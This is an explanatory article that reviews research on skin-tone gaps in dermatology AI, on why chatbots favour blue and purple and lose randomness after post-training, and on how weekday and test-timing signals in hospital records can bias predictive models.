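About 400 pictures were enough to close the gap for both models, although the researchers doubt that the collection is large enough to train a model from scratch.

The researchers had also retrained DeepDerm on its original data with three methods meant to make a model work equally well across groups. None narrowed the gap, which they take as further evidence that the data was at fault. But the test was weak because the original pictures had no skin tone labels, so the methods balanced performance across the five sources of the pictures instead.

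The fine-tuning experiment is direct evidence that training data contributed to the gap, but it is less certain which property of the data mattered. The new pictures added dark skin, but also rare diseases, ordinary photographs and biopsy labels for doubtful lesions. Fine-tuning on the same number of pictures of light skin would help to separate these effects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a 2024 review, gives some support for skin tone or ethnicity as a factor. It describes a model that had trained mainly on East Asian skin and did poorly on white American patients.

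Labels can add to the problem. Three dermatologists judged the Stanford photographs without seeing the biopsy results. Their majority vote identified 93% of the common cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin. If a developer used such votes as labels, the model would learn to classify many cancers on dark skin as benign.

Dark skin is still scarce in the available data. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined the public collections into one set of more than 1.1 million images and found that types V and VI made up 5.8%.

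### Recent tests of classifiers and chatbots

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled results from six studies that reported accuracy by skin tone. The average AUC was 0.89 for lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI). The difference is statistically significant, but pooling does not remove differences in disease between the groups, so part of the gap may be unrelated to skin tone.

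General models that can interpret images have had mixed results. A dermatologist found that SkinGPT-4, which describes skin conditions in words, gave less accurate diagnoses for the darkest skin than for the lightest. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) puts the difference at 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested three phone apps and ChatGPT, then running the older model GPT-4o, on 102 of the Stanford pictures. ChatGPT named the correct condition in 10 of 34 pictures of light skin and 6 of 34 of dark skin. When asked only whether a lesion was cancerous, it caught 9 of 17 cancers in each group. With so few cancers, the study could have missed a large gap between the groups. It showed more clearly that all four products were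 poor at finding cancer on any skin, with an average sensitivity of 47%.

Shah and Agarwal also used OpenAI's tools to build a custom version of ChatGPT from the other 554 pictures, and it did no better. This is consistent with the fine-tuning result, because these tools probably supply the pictures as reference material without retraining the network.

### Products in clinical use

The National Health Service (NHS) uses DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. Staff photograph a lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, and DERM assigns it to one of seven categories, choosing the most serious if it finds features of several. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported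 in October that DERM had gone live across 18 NHS trusts in that region.

Britain's health guidance body, NICE, allowed this use for three years while the company gathers more evidence, provided that a health professional also reviews the lesions of people with black or brown skin. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) puts DERM's sensitivity in NHS services at 97%, based on company data, but almost all the evidence comes from white patients. One of the main studies had no Black participants, and in another 1% of participants were Black. Fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people, so even a large study will include few of these cases.

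The company's recent data included no missed cancers on dark skin, but NICE considered the data too limited to be reassuring. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports earlier results for 159 lesions on skin of types V and VI, of which 94 had a final diagnosis. Only two were cancers, one of them at an early stage. DERM referred both, but a tool that missed half of all cancers would still catch both a quarter of the time.

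Black and Asian patients are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM cannot assess. Patients with such lesions normally go straight to a dermatologist, so DERM's accuracy figures leave out some of the lesions that matter most for people with dark skin.

The latest independent study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), adds little evidence on dark skin. It followed 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at an NHS trust in north-west England, of which only four were from patients recorded as African and 16 from patients recorded as Asian. Among lesions with biopsy results, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, higher than the dermatologists' 88.5%, but its specificity was only 21%. Human reviewers also referred four lesions that DERM had classified as benign and that proved to be cancers. NICE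 reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged, and its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* still describes the evidence on black and brown skin as limited.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised DermaSensor in 2024 for use by primary care doctors. It measures how light scatters in the skin instead of analysing photographs, so the results for image classifiers may not apply to it. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, gives its sensitivity as 95.5%. However, the agency warned that data on the device's sensitivity for skin types IV to VI was limited, according to *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary. The 2025 review also lists SkinVision, a smartphone app, as authorised in the European Union.

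## Why chatbots answer blue and design in purple

Chatbots tend to choose the same colour when any colour would do. In one experiment, ten language models picking from a list of ten colour names chose blue more than nine times out of ten. When a user asks for a web page without mentioning colour, models often make it purple. The preference for blue is harmless, but the same inability to vary an answer makes models miss racial quotas they have been told to meet. Experiments on open models show that post-training turns mild preferences into near certainties. It is much less clear where the preferences come from, especially for purple.

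### Blue from a list of ten

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) includes a prompt that lists blue, yellow, red and green, with instructions to treat the words as arbitrary labels with no meaning and choose one. Every answer is correct, so researchers must ask many times to find a preference.

Puneet Kumar Bajaj collected 4,000 such choices from five American and five Chinese models. In half the trials, the options were hex codes, which web designers use to specify colours (#0000FF is pure blue). The models chose blue in 67.2% of these trials, compared with the 10% expected by chance. In the other half, where the options were colour names, the models chose blue 91.8% of the time and never chose six of the ten names.

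The preference for blue grew when Bajaj replaced the colour codes with names, which suggests that it was not caused by codes for blue being especially common in training data. The result does not show whether the models favour the colour or just the word "blue". The models chose the first option in the list 14.1% of the time, so order had a small effect, but far too small to produce the preference for blue.

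Culture made almost no difference. Chinese models answering in Chinese did not favour red, which made up 3.85% of choices overall. Bajaj suggests that the models learned from their training text to link blue with pleasant things, but did not test this.

Blue is also people's favourite colour, though by a much smaller margin, with 23% to 33% naming it in surveys. One commenter on the LessWrong post *favorite colors of some llms* thought the models' answers were not far from the human pattern. Another compared them to other cases of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same answer when others are possible, as when asked to flip a coin. Bajaj's figures are consistent with both views, since the models share people's favourite but choose it about three times as often. The comparison is loose because naming a favourite is a different task from picking an option from a list.

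### An index of randomness

RandomBench, a test from June 2026, measures how evenly a model chooses between equal options. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 tasks, half in text and half with pictures. They told the models to choose at random in each task, and repeated each task 50 times with reasoning turned off.

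Their randomness index is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If there are K options and the model chooses option k in a fraction p<sub>k</sub> of the trials, the index is

RI = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p<sub>K</sub> ln p<sub>K</sub>) / ln K

The index is 1 if the model chooses every option equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. In one task, the model had to pick a square from a three-by-three grid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the middle square on the right 49 times out of 50, so one fraction is 0.98, another is 0.02 and the other seven are zero and add nothing. The index is

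RI = −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) / ln 9 = (0.020 + 0.078) / 2.197 = 0.045

Even a perfectly random chooser would average about 0.96 on this task, because 50 picks rarely fall evenly across nine squares. The table gives each model's average index.

| | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Pictures, English | Pictures, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
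| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

With the models set to always give their most probable answer, Bajaj's results for all ten together give an index, on the same scale, of 0.52 for codes and 0.15 for names.

Chatbots do not favour blue in every task. When choosing among coloured shapes, Kimi K2.5 picked a green star 50 times out of 50 in Chinese and 38 times in English, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always picked a triangle in English. The options differed in both colour and shape, so either could explain Kimi's preference for the green star.

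Zheng and colleagues also report that the models people rate most highly tend to choose least randomly. They suspect that training models to follow instructions makes their choices more predictable. They can't confirm this because their seven models come from seven companies and differ in too many other ways, but other researchers have compared versions of the same model.

### Quotas for race and coat colour

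Developers sometimes have a language model write the prompts for an image generator, with quotas to keep the pictures varied. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested whether models can meet such quotas. They asked each of six models for 1,000 prompts describing a person in a coat. The instructions set target percentages for race, based on US census figures, and asked for seven coat colours to appear equally often.

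Each request was separate, so a model could not count what it had already written. It could meet the targets only by choosing at random with the right probabilities. The first table shows the results for race.

| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3 | Llama-4 Scout | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 70.5% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.5% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
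| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 29.1% |
| Other | 3.4% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance from target | | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The second shows the results for coat colour.

| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3 | Llama-4 Scout | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
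| Black | 14.3% | 1% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| White | 14.3% | 3% | 15% | 2% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Red | 14.3% | 28% | 23% | 39% | 0% | 1% | 54% |
| Blue | 14.3% | 0% | 1% | 20% | 0% | 19% | 2% |
| Green | 14.3% | 54% | 28% | 28% | 96% | 55% | 29% |
| Yellow | 14.3% | 11% | 13% | 4% | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Brown | 14.3% | 4% | 11% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 1% |
| Distance from target | | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

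The last row of each table is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. It is the sum of the amounts by which categories exceed their targets. Llama-3.3 exceeded its colour target only for green, by 96 − 14.3 = 81.7 percentage points, so its distance is 0.82.

Green was the most common coat colour for four models and red for the other two. None of GPT-4o's coats were blue. The preference for blue in Bajaj's lists evidently does not extend to every task that involves a colour.

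The racial errors also varied between models. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people and about five times as many Asian people as requested, while Llama-4 Scout described twice as many Hispanic people as requested and almost no Black people. Most image generators skew towards white people when nobody specifies race, but here only Llama-3.3 described more white people than requested.

Every model was further from its target for colour than for race, but the race targets are easier to get close to. A model that described only green coats would have a distance of 0.86, while one that described only white people would have 0.43, so GPT-4o's 0.39 for race is very poor.

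The models missed the other targets too. GPT-4o made 75% of the people men and Llama-4 Scout made 97% of them women, when the target was close to half men and half women. A developer can avoid these biases by having an ordinary program pick the race and coat colour at random, then asking the model to write a prompt with those details.

### From a mild preference to near certainty

A chatbot's software normally picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a model that gave "blue" a probability of 30% would answer blue about 30% of the time. When a chatbot gives the same answer nine times out of ten, it is usually because the model assigns that answer a high probability.

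West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, traced one such preference to pretraining. They asked versions of Llama-3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base model, which had only been through pretraining, mildly favoured 7, as people do. Four post-trained versions favoured 7 much more strongly, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's.

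The models spread their numbers more evenly when they gave ten in one answer, because each number could depend on the earlier ones. But the post-trained versions avoided repeats, most often giving ten different numbers. A random list of ten usually contains repeats, as the base model's lists did.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, looked more closely at which part of training is responsible. They told models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked 200 times. They calculated the total variation distance between the answers and the target, averaged over five targets. A model that always answers A in the 70/30 task has a distance of 0.30.

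OLMo-2 is useful for this because its developers released a copy of the model after every stage of training. The table also includes three versions of another model, Qwen2.5.

| Version | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 after pretraining | 0.236 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on answers a program can check | 0.442 |
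| Qwen2.5 after pretraining | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5 after further pretraining, without instructions | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 after instruction training | 0.540 |

The distance grew at each stage of OLMo-2's post-training. More training of any kind might have had that effect, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder as a control. It started from the same base model and was pretrained further on trillions of tokens, but its distance did not grow. Training to follow instructions therefore seems to matter, not just the amount of training.

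Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of post-training directly. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's weights to find the change, then added a fraction α of that change back to the base model:

weights = base weights + α × (post-trained weights − base weights)

The parameter α scales the change that post-training made to each weight. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the post-trained model, and higher values exaggerate the change. For example, if post-training moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, that weight is 0.50 when α is 0.5 and 0.65 when α is 1.25. The prompt was the same for every value of α.

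| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, first stage of post-training | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction training | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

As α rose from 0 to 1.25, the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. This is good evidence that post-training causes the loss of randomness, because nothing else changed. But the tasks involved numbers and letters, and none of these studies compared colour choices before and after post-training, so applying the same explanation to blue is an inference.

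A little sharpening in post-training could be enough to produce a strong preference for blue. Suppose a base model chooses blue 30% of the time and each of nine other colours 7.8% of the time, which makes blue 3.9 times as likely as any one rival. If post-training squares that ratio, blue's share rises to 62%. Cubing the ratio gives 86%, and raising it to the fourth power gives 96%. Real training does not follow such a neat rule, but it could turn a preference about as strong as people's into one like Bajaj's without any new information about blue.

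Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, does not solve the problem. For some tasks, Jang and colleagues found a gap of 14 between the scores GPT-4o gave its top two answers, which makes the first about 1.2 million times as likely as the second (e¹⁴). The software divides this gap by the temperature, so at 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, the gap is still 7, or odds of about 1,100 to 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17.

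GPT-4o can report the probabilities it was given even when its choices don't follow them. When the target was 70% A, it chose A 200 times out of 200, but when asked to describe the results of many such choices, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five tasks, its average distance from the target probabilities was 0.52 when choosing and 0.03 when describing. Forbidding the most common answer doesn't help much. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of requests, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

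The reason post-training has this effect is less certain. Much of it rewards giving a single best answer, which suits a sum or a historical date, and models may learn to do the same for questions with many good answers. Human ratings are probably not essential to the effect, since Jang and colleagues found the same loss of randomness in Mistral-7B, whose developers say its post-training consisted only of imitating example answers.

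### Purple web pages and Tailwind's indigo buttons

By late 2025 purple had become a recognised sign of an AI-made website. According to Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), language models almost always use the Inter typeface and purple gradients on a white background when asked for a landing page without further guidance.

The best-known explanation concerns Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages with short codes such as "bg-indigo-500", which gives a button a bluish-purple background. In August 2025 Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, jokingly apologised online for having made every button indigo five years earlier in Tailwind UI, a set of ready-made page components. He said this had led to every AI-generated interface being indigo too. GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend* says models treat indigo-500 as the normal choice because it appears more often than other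 colours in the training data. A post on DEV Community, *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)*, adds that AI-made purple pages may reinforce this bias when they become training data.

None of these accounts includes a test. Wathan was joking, and the two articles present his explanation as established without counting colours in any training data or retraining a model. Anthropic's broader explanation is that models produce safe designs because those dominate the web. That explains why the designs look alike better than why they are purple, since blue or grey would seem just as safe.

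The Tailwind explanation is a conjecture, but a plausible one, because code written with the toolkit names its colours in text that a language model can learn directly. Researchers could test it with Nadkarni and colleagues' method, by changing "indigo" to "green" in the relevant training pages and retraining the model. If the new model made green pages, that would support Wathan's explanation.

Ken Imoto's *Why AI-Generated UIs Are All the Same Color* describes 480 trials in which four models gave hex codes for 40 colour swatches, three times each. The trials measure how accurately models read colours from an image, so they cannot explain which colours models choose for a page.

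It is also unclear how dominant purple is. In *design slop report*, Krebs checked landing pages that people had presented on the technology forum Hacker News. A program loaded each page and looked for the patterns, as Krebs explains in *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*. An indigo or violet accent appeared on 53 pages (10.7%), and a permanently dark look appeared on 20.3%. The count of purple pages does not measure how often models choose purple by default, since some of the pages may be human work and some builders may have asked for another colour.

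AI design tools vary in the colours they use. *Design Theater* (2026) gave several tools the same 24 tasks and measured the distance between their colours, which was 20.6 for Claude and Vercel's v0 and 39.7 for Bolt and ChatGPT. The tools differed less in layout and overall appearance.

Colours can also change with what a model knows about the user. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) examined 120 personal websites that models had made for people of different ages and genders. Of the dark blue sites, 77% of GPT's and 83% of DeepSeek's were for men. The models used pink and purple only for women. Purple went mainly to young women and green to older women. This use of purple follows a gender stereotype, which a default inherited from Tailwind would not explain.

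The platform people use to build a site is another possible source. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) examined 73 websites that graduate students had built with one such platform, Lovable, each for a different business. The marking scheme rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look, but 88% of the sites still fell into six visual groups. The researchers could not tell whether the similarity came from the language model, Lovable's templates or the students.

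Banning purple may produce a new default, much as banning 42 produced 37. Anthropic found that Claude, when told to avoid common typefaces, tended to settle on Space Grotesk instead. *WebViSE* (2026), a paper on training models to make websites, includes instructions against replacing an unrequested dark or neon design with beige or cream. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) avoids setting a new default by listing the ways pages can differ, drawing a value for each at random, and asking the model to build the page, which made the pages more varied.

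### Why the answer and the design differ

Naming a colour and designing a page are different tasks, so a model can have a different favourite in each. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that models have strong, repeatable preferences among equally good options, but that seemingly unimportant changes to the question can radically alter them.

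*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) shows the same thing with brands in 42 product categories. When asked to name a brand, a model gave its usual answer 89% of the time. When asked to recommend several brands and then pick one, it picked that brand 31% of the time. The most common sports shoe brand across models changed from Nike to Brooks, and the most common browser from Chrome to Firefox. The famous brands still appeared on 83% of the models' lists, and a random draw from those lists would have picked the usual brand 30% of the time, about as often as the models did.

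Blue may likewise be the usual answer to a question about colours in general, and purple may be the usual colour for a page. That would also fit the coats, for which the usual answer was green or red. But no study described here has traced both preferences in a single model.

### Lighthouses and the limits of training data

The simplest explanation for a model's favourite, that it was common in the training data, does not always hold. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that it failed for a different habit, reusing the same words in stories. The two Cornell researchers asked four models for 20,000 stories, using prompts as bare as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3%.

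The researchers then looked for these words in published novels and in the public training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models. The table shows how often each word appears per million words.

| | "lighthouse" | "Elias" |
|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | 3,005 | 2,428 |
| Published novels | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 10.1 | 52.7 |

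"Lighthouse" was about 300 times as common in the generated stories as in the post-training fiction, the nearest match. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4%) contained any of the 11 words. The rest included a lot of fan fiction, crude humour and adult content.

The data may still have contributed. The share of stories with one of the words rose from 3.0% in the first stage of post-training to 8.0% in the second and 10.9% in the third. OLMo-2 lost its randomness over the same kinds of stages. A few examples at the right stage could have a large effect.

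The comparison may also exaggerate the mismatch. Many of the post-training stories answer detailed requests, such as one for a story about a particular cartoon character, and these stories are unlikely to be about a lighthouse keeper. A fairer comparison would use only stories that answer equally bare requests, as with the captions in the study of gender bias in Stable Diffusion. Lighthouses might be much more common among those, though they would have to be very common to account for half of all stories.

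Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but did not test, that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves quiet tales about lighthouse keepers as the safest option. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) found more generally that stories by ten models resembled one another more than human-written stories did. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid made little difference.

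The lighthouse study weakens the argument that Tailwind's indigo explains the purple, because that argument assumes a model's default colour was the most common one in its data. Post-training can make a rare choice dominant and might also have suppressed a common one, so even an accurate count of indigo buttons would not show where the purple came from. Comparing the colours of pages made by a base model and by its post-trained versions would at least show at which stage the purple appears.

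## The weekday signal in hospital records

At two Boston hospitals, patients with a normal white blood cell count on a Sunday were about as likely to die within the next few years as patients with an abnormal count on a Wednesday. This is probably because hospitals do most routine tests on working days, so a Sunday test often means that a doctor is worried. A model can use the day as a sign of that worry. It is less clear whether using the weekday makes a model biased, because the day does help to predict who will die.

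### Why a Sunday test is a bad sign

An example with invented numbers shows how the day of a blood test can help predict whether a patient will die. Over a year, a hospital tests 500 seriously ill patients on Wednesdays and 500 on Sundays, since people fall ill on any day. It also tests 5,000 routine patients on Wednesdays but only 500 on Sundays, when most of its clinics are closed. Of the ill patients, 20% die within three years, compared with 2% of the routine patients. The test result is abnormal for half of the ill patients and a tenth of the routine ones, whether or not they later die.

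| | Ill patients | Routine patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, normal result | 250 | 4,500 | 140 | 2.9% |
| Wednesday, abnormal result | 250 | 500 | 60 | 8.0% |
| Sunday, normal result | 250 | 450 | 59 | 8.4% |
| Sunday, abnormal result | 250 | 50 | 51 | 17.0% |

Patients with a normal result on a Sunday have a slightly higher risk of death than patients with an abnormal one on a Wednesday. The hospital tests the same number of ill people on both days, but far fewer healthy people on Sundays. Illness is the confounder, because it affects both the day of the test and the chance of death.

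The number of tests also gives information about a patient's health. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Doctors grade such patients by their general health, and those in the fourth class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, the healthiest.

### Timing against test results

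Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the timing of laboratory tests predicts patients' survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients who visited the two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For each of 272 common tests, they picked one of a patient's results at random and predicted whether the patient would still be alive in July 2009.

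Merely having had a test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 tests, the patients who had them were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

The white blood cell count shows the effect of timing most clearly. A low or high count can be a sign of disease. The table compares survival rates for patients with normal counts taken at times when doctors seldom order the test and patients with abnormal counts taken at more usual times.

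| Normal count | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| At 4 am: 85.4% | At 4 pm: 93.0% | At 4 pm: 91.4% |
| On a Sunday: 87.8% | On a Wednesday: 87.4% | On a Wednesday: 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test: 78.9% | At least a year after the last test: 97.4% | At least a year after the last test: 95.3% |

The researchers then built several simple models for each of the 210 tests where this was possible. One used only age, sex and race. Another added the test result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. A third instead added the timing, meaning the hour, the weekday and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on the first model, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%).

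The weekday contributed least to predicting death. It was the best predictor for only seven of the 210 tests (3%), while the time since the last test was best for 76, the test result for 56 and the hour for 47. In models without data on earlier tests, the weekday was the best predictor for 14 of 248 (6%). The study is strong evidence that the timing of tests predicts death, but most of the effect comes from the hour and the time since the last test.

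The role of doctors' worry is inferred, since nobody varied the timing of tests to check it. Early-morning tests were much more common among people staying in hospital, and allowing for this explained part of the effect of the hour but not all of it. Some blood values also rise and fall over the day, so the hour can partly reflect biology. A weekly cycle in the body seems a much less likely explanation for the difference between Sundays and Wednesdays.

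### Fractures and the circumstances of an X-ray

A model can pick up such circumstances even if nobody gives it a date or time. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) retrained the final layer of an existing image network on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, separately for each of 20 targets. One target was whether the patient had a fracture, five were facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 concerned hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order.

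The network predicted all 20 variables better than chance. It identified the scanner model almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.98 for the scanner's brand and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The network was less accurate at predicting the day of the week, one of the 14 process variables, which was simplified to weekday or weekend. A hospital may use different scanners at weekends, and more of its weekend patients may be emergencies, which could make the day predictable from an image even though it doesn't change how a hip looks.

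For fractures, the AUC was 0.78. To find out what this depended on, the researchers paired the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture with fracture-free X-rays that were similar in other ways. If the X-rays in a pair came from similar scanners and had similar priority, for example, the network could not use those facts to tell them apart.

| How the researchers chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC for fracture |
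|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than guessing. In the random comparison, according to Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint, it flagged 155 of the 207 fractures and wrongly flagged 49 of 209 other X-rays. After full matching, it still flagged 153 fractures but also wrongly flagged 128 of 204 other X-rays.

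The process variables were confounders, linked to both the appearance of the image and the chance of a fracture. They also predicted fractures better than the image did. A model that used only process variables had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve it. Because the researchers matched on all the variables together, the experiment does not show how much the weekday contributed, though it probably contributed much less than the scanner.

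Other fracture models may not have this fault. Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on. That model was trained on about twice as many X-rays, a larger share of which showed fractures. It also cropped each image to the hip joint before checking for a fracture. The New York network processed the whole image at low resolution and had only 572 training images with fractures. Cropping may have removed misleading details at the edges, as it did with the surgical ink that misled a skin cancer classifier.

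The Boston and New York models were research models. Neither team built them for use on patients.

### Missed appointments and longer waits

Some deployed software uses the weekday to predict whether patients will miss their appointments. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records systems, built such a tool into its software. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the tool used the time and day of the appointment along with the patient's history and personal details, including ethnicity, financial class and body mass index.

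Clinics can use these predictions to overbook, giving two patients the same slot when one will probably not come. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied this practice with data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. With state-of-the-art scheduling methods, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

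The extra waiting comes from how the scheduling program uses the predictions. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-hour session with four half-hour slots and five patients, three of them Black. To keep the doctor busy without causing long delays, the program gives the shared slot and the next one to the patients least likely to come. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that each Black patient has a 60% chance of coming, each other patient has a 90% chance, and everyone who comes arrives on time.

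| Slot | Who has it | Average wait for a patient who comes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | One non-Black patient | 0 minutes |
| 9:30 | Two Black patients | 9 minutes each |
| 10:00 | One Black patient | 10.8 minutes |
| 10:30 | One non-Black patient | 6.5 minutes |

For a patient in the shared slot, there is a 60% chance that the other patient also comes and then a 50% chance of being seen second, so the average wait is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 minutes. The 10:00 patient waits 30 minutes if both patients in the shared slot come, which gives an average of 0.6² × 30 = 10.8 minutes. The 10:30 patient waits only if all three Black patients come, which gives an average of 0.6³ × 30 = 6.5 minutes. Black patients wait 9.6 minutes on average and the others 3.2, even though every prediction is accurate and the program has no information about race.

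Shanklin and colleagues compare four ways to narrow the gap. The last column shows how much worse the schedule becomes overall, counting patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

| Change to the system | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted chance of coming | None | 14% |
| Leave out postcode, marital status and employment | 10% | 4% |
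| Minimise the waits of the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group likely to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

The second option still lets the model use the weekday and the patient's past missed appointments. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the missed appointments, which correlate with race. The weekday could also contribute if Black patients tended to book on different days, but the researchers did not test its effect separately. The last option works best and is the only one of the four that uses patients' race.

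Without such a change, the gap could reinforce itself. In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani suggests that long waits may make patients less engaged with their care, so they miss more appointments. The next model would then rate them as even less reliable.

The same predictions can also help patients. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) loses about 250,000 appointment slots a year to no-shows and considered using Epic's tool for overbooking. *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021) reports that UCSF staff built a model that used only the appointment's time and weekday, how far ahead the patient had booked, and past missed appointments. It performed about as well as Epic's, so the ethnicity and other personal details in Epic's model had added little. Because past absences can still reflect poverty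 or illness, UCSF decided against overbooking and used its model only to offer reminders and other help, such as a ride to the clinic. Missed appointments fell by an average of 9% in 12 departments. Epic has since improved its own model, according to UCSF's Sara Murray.

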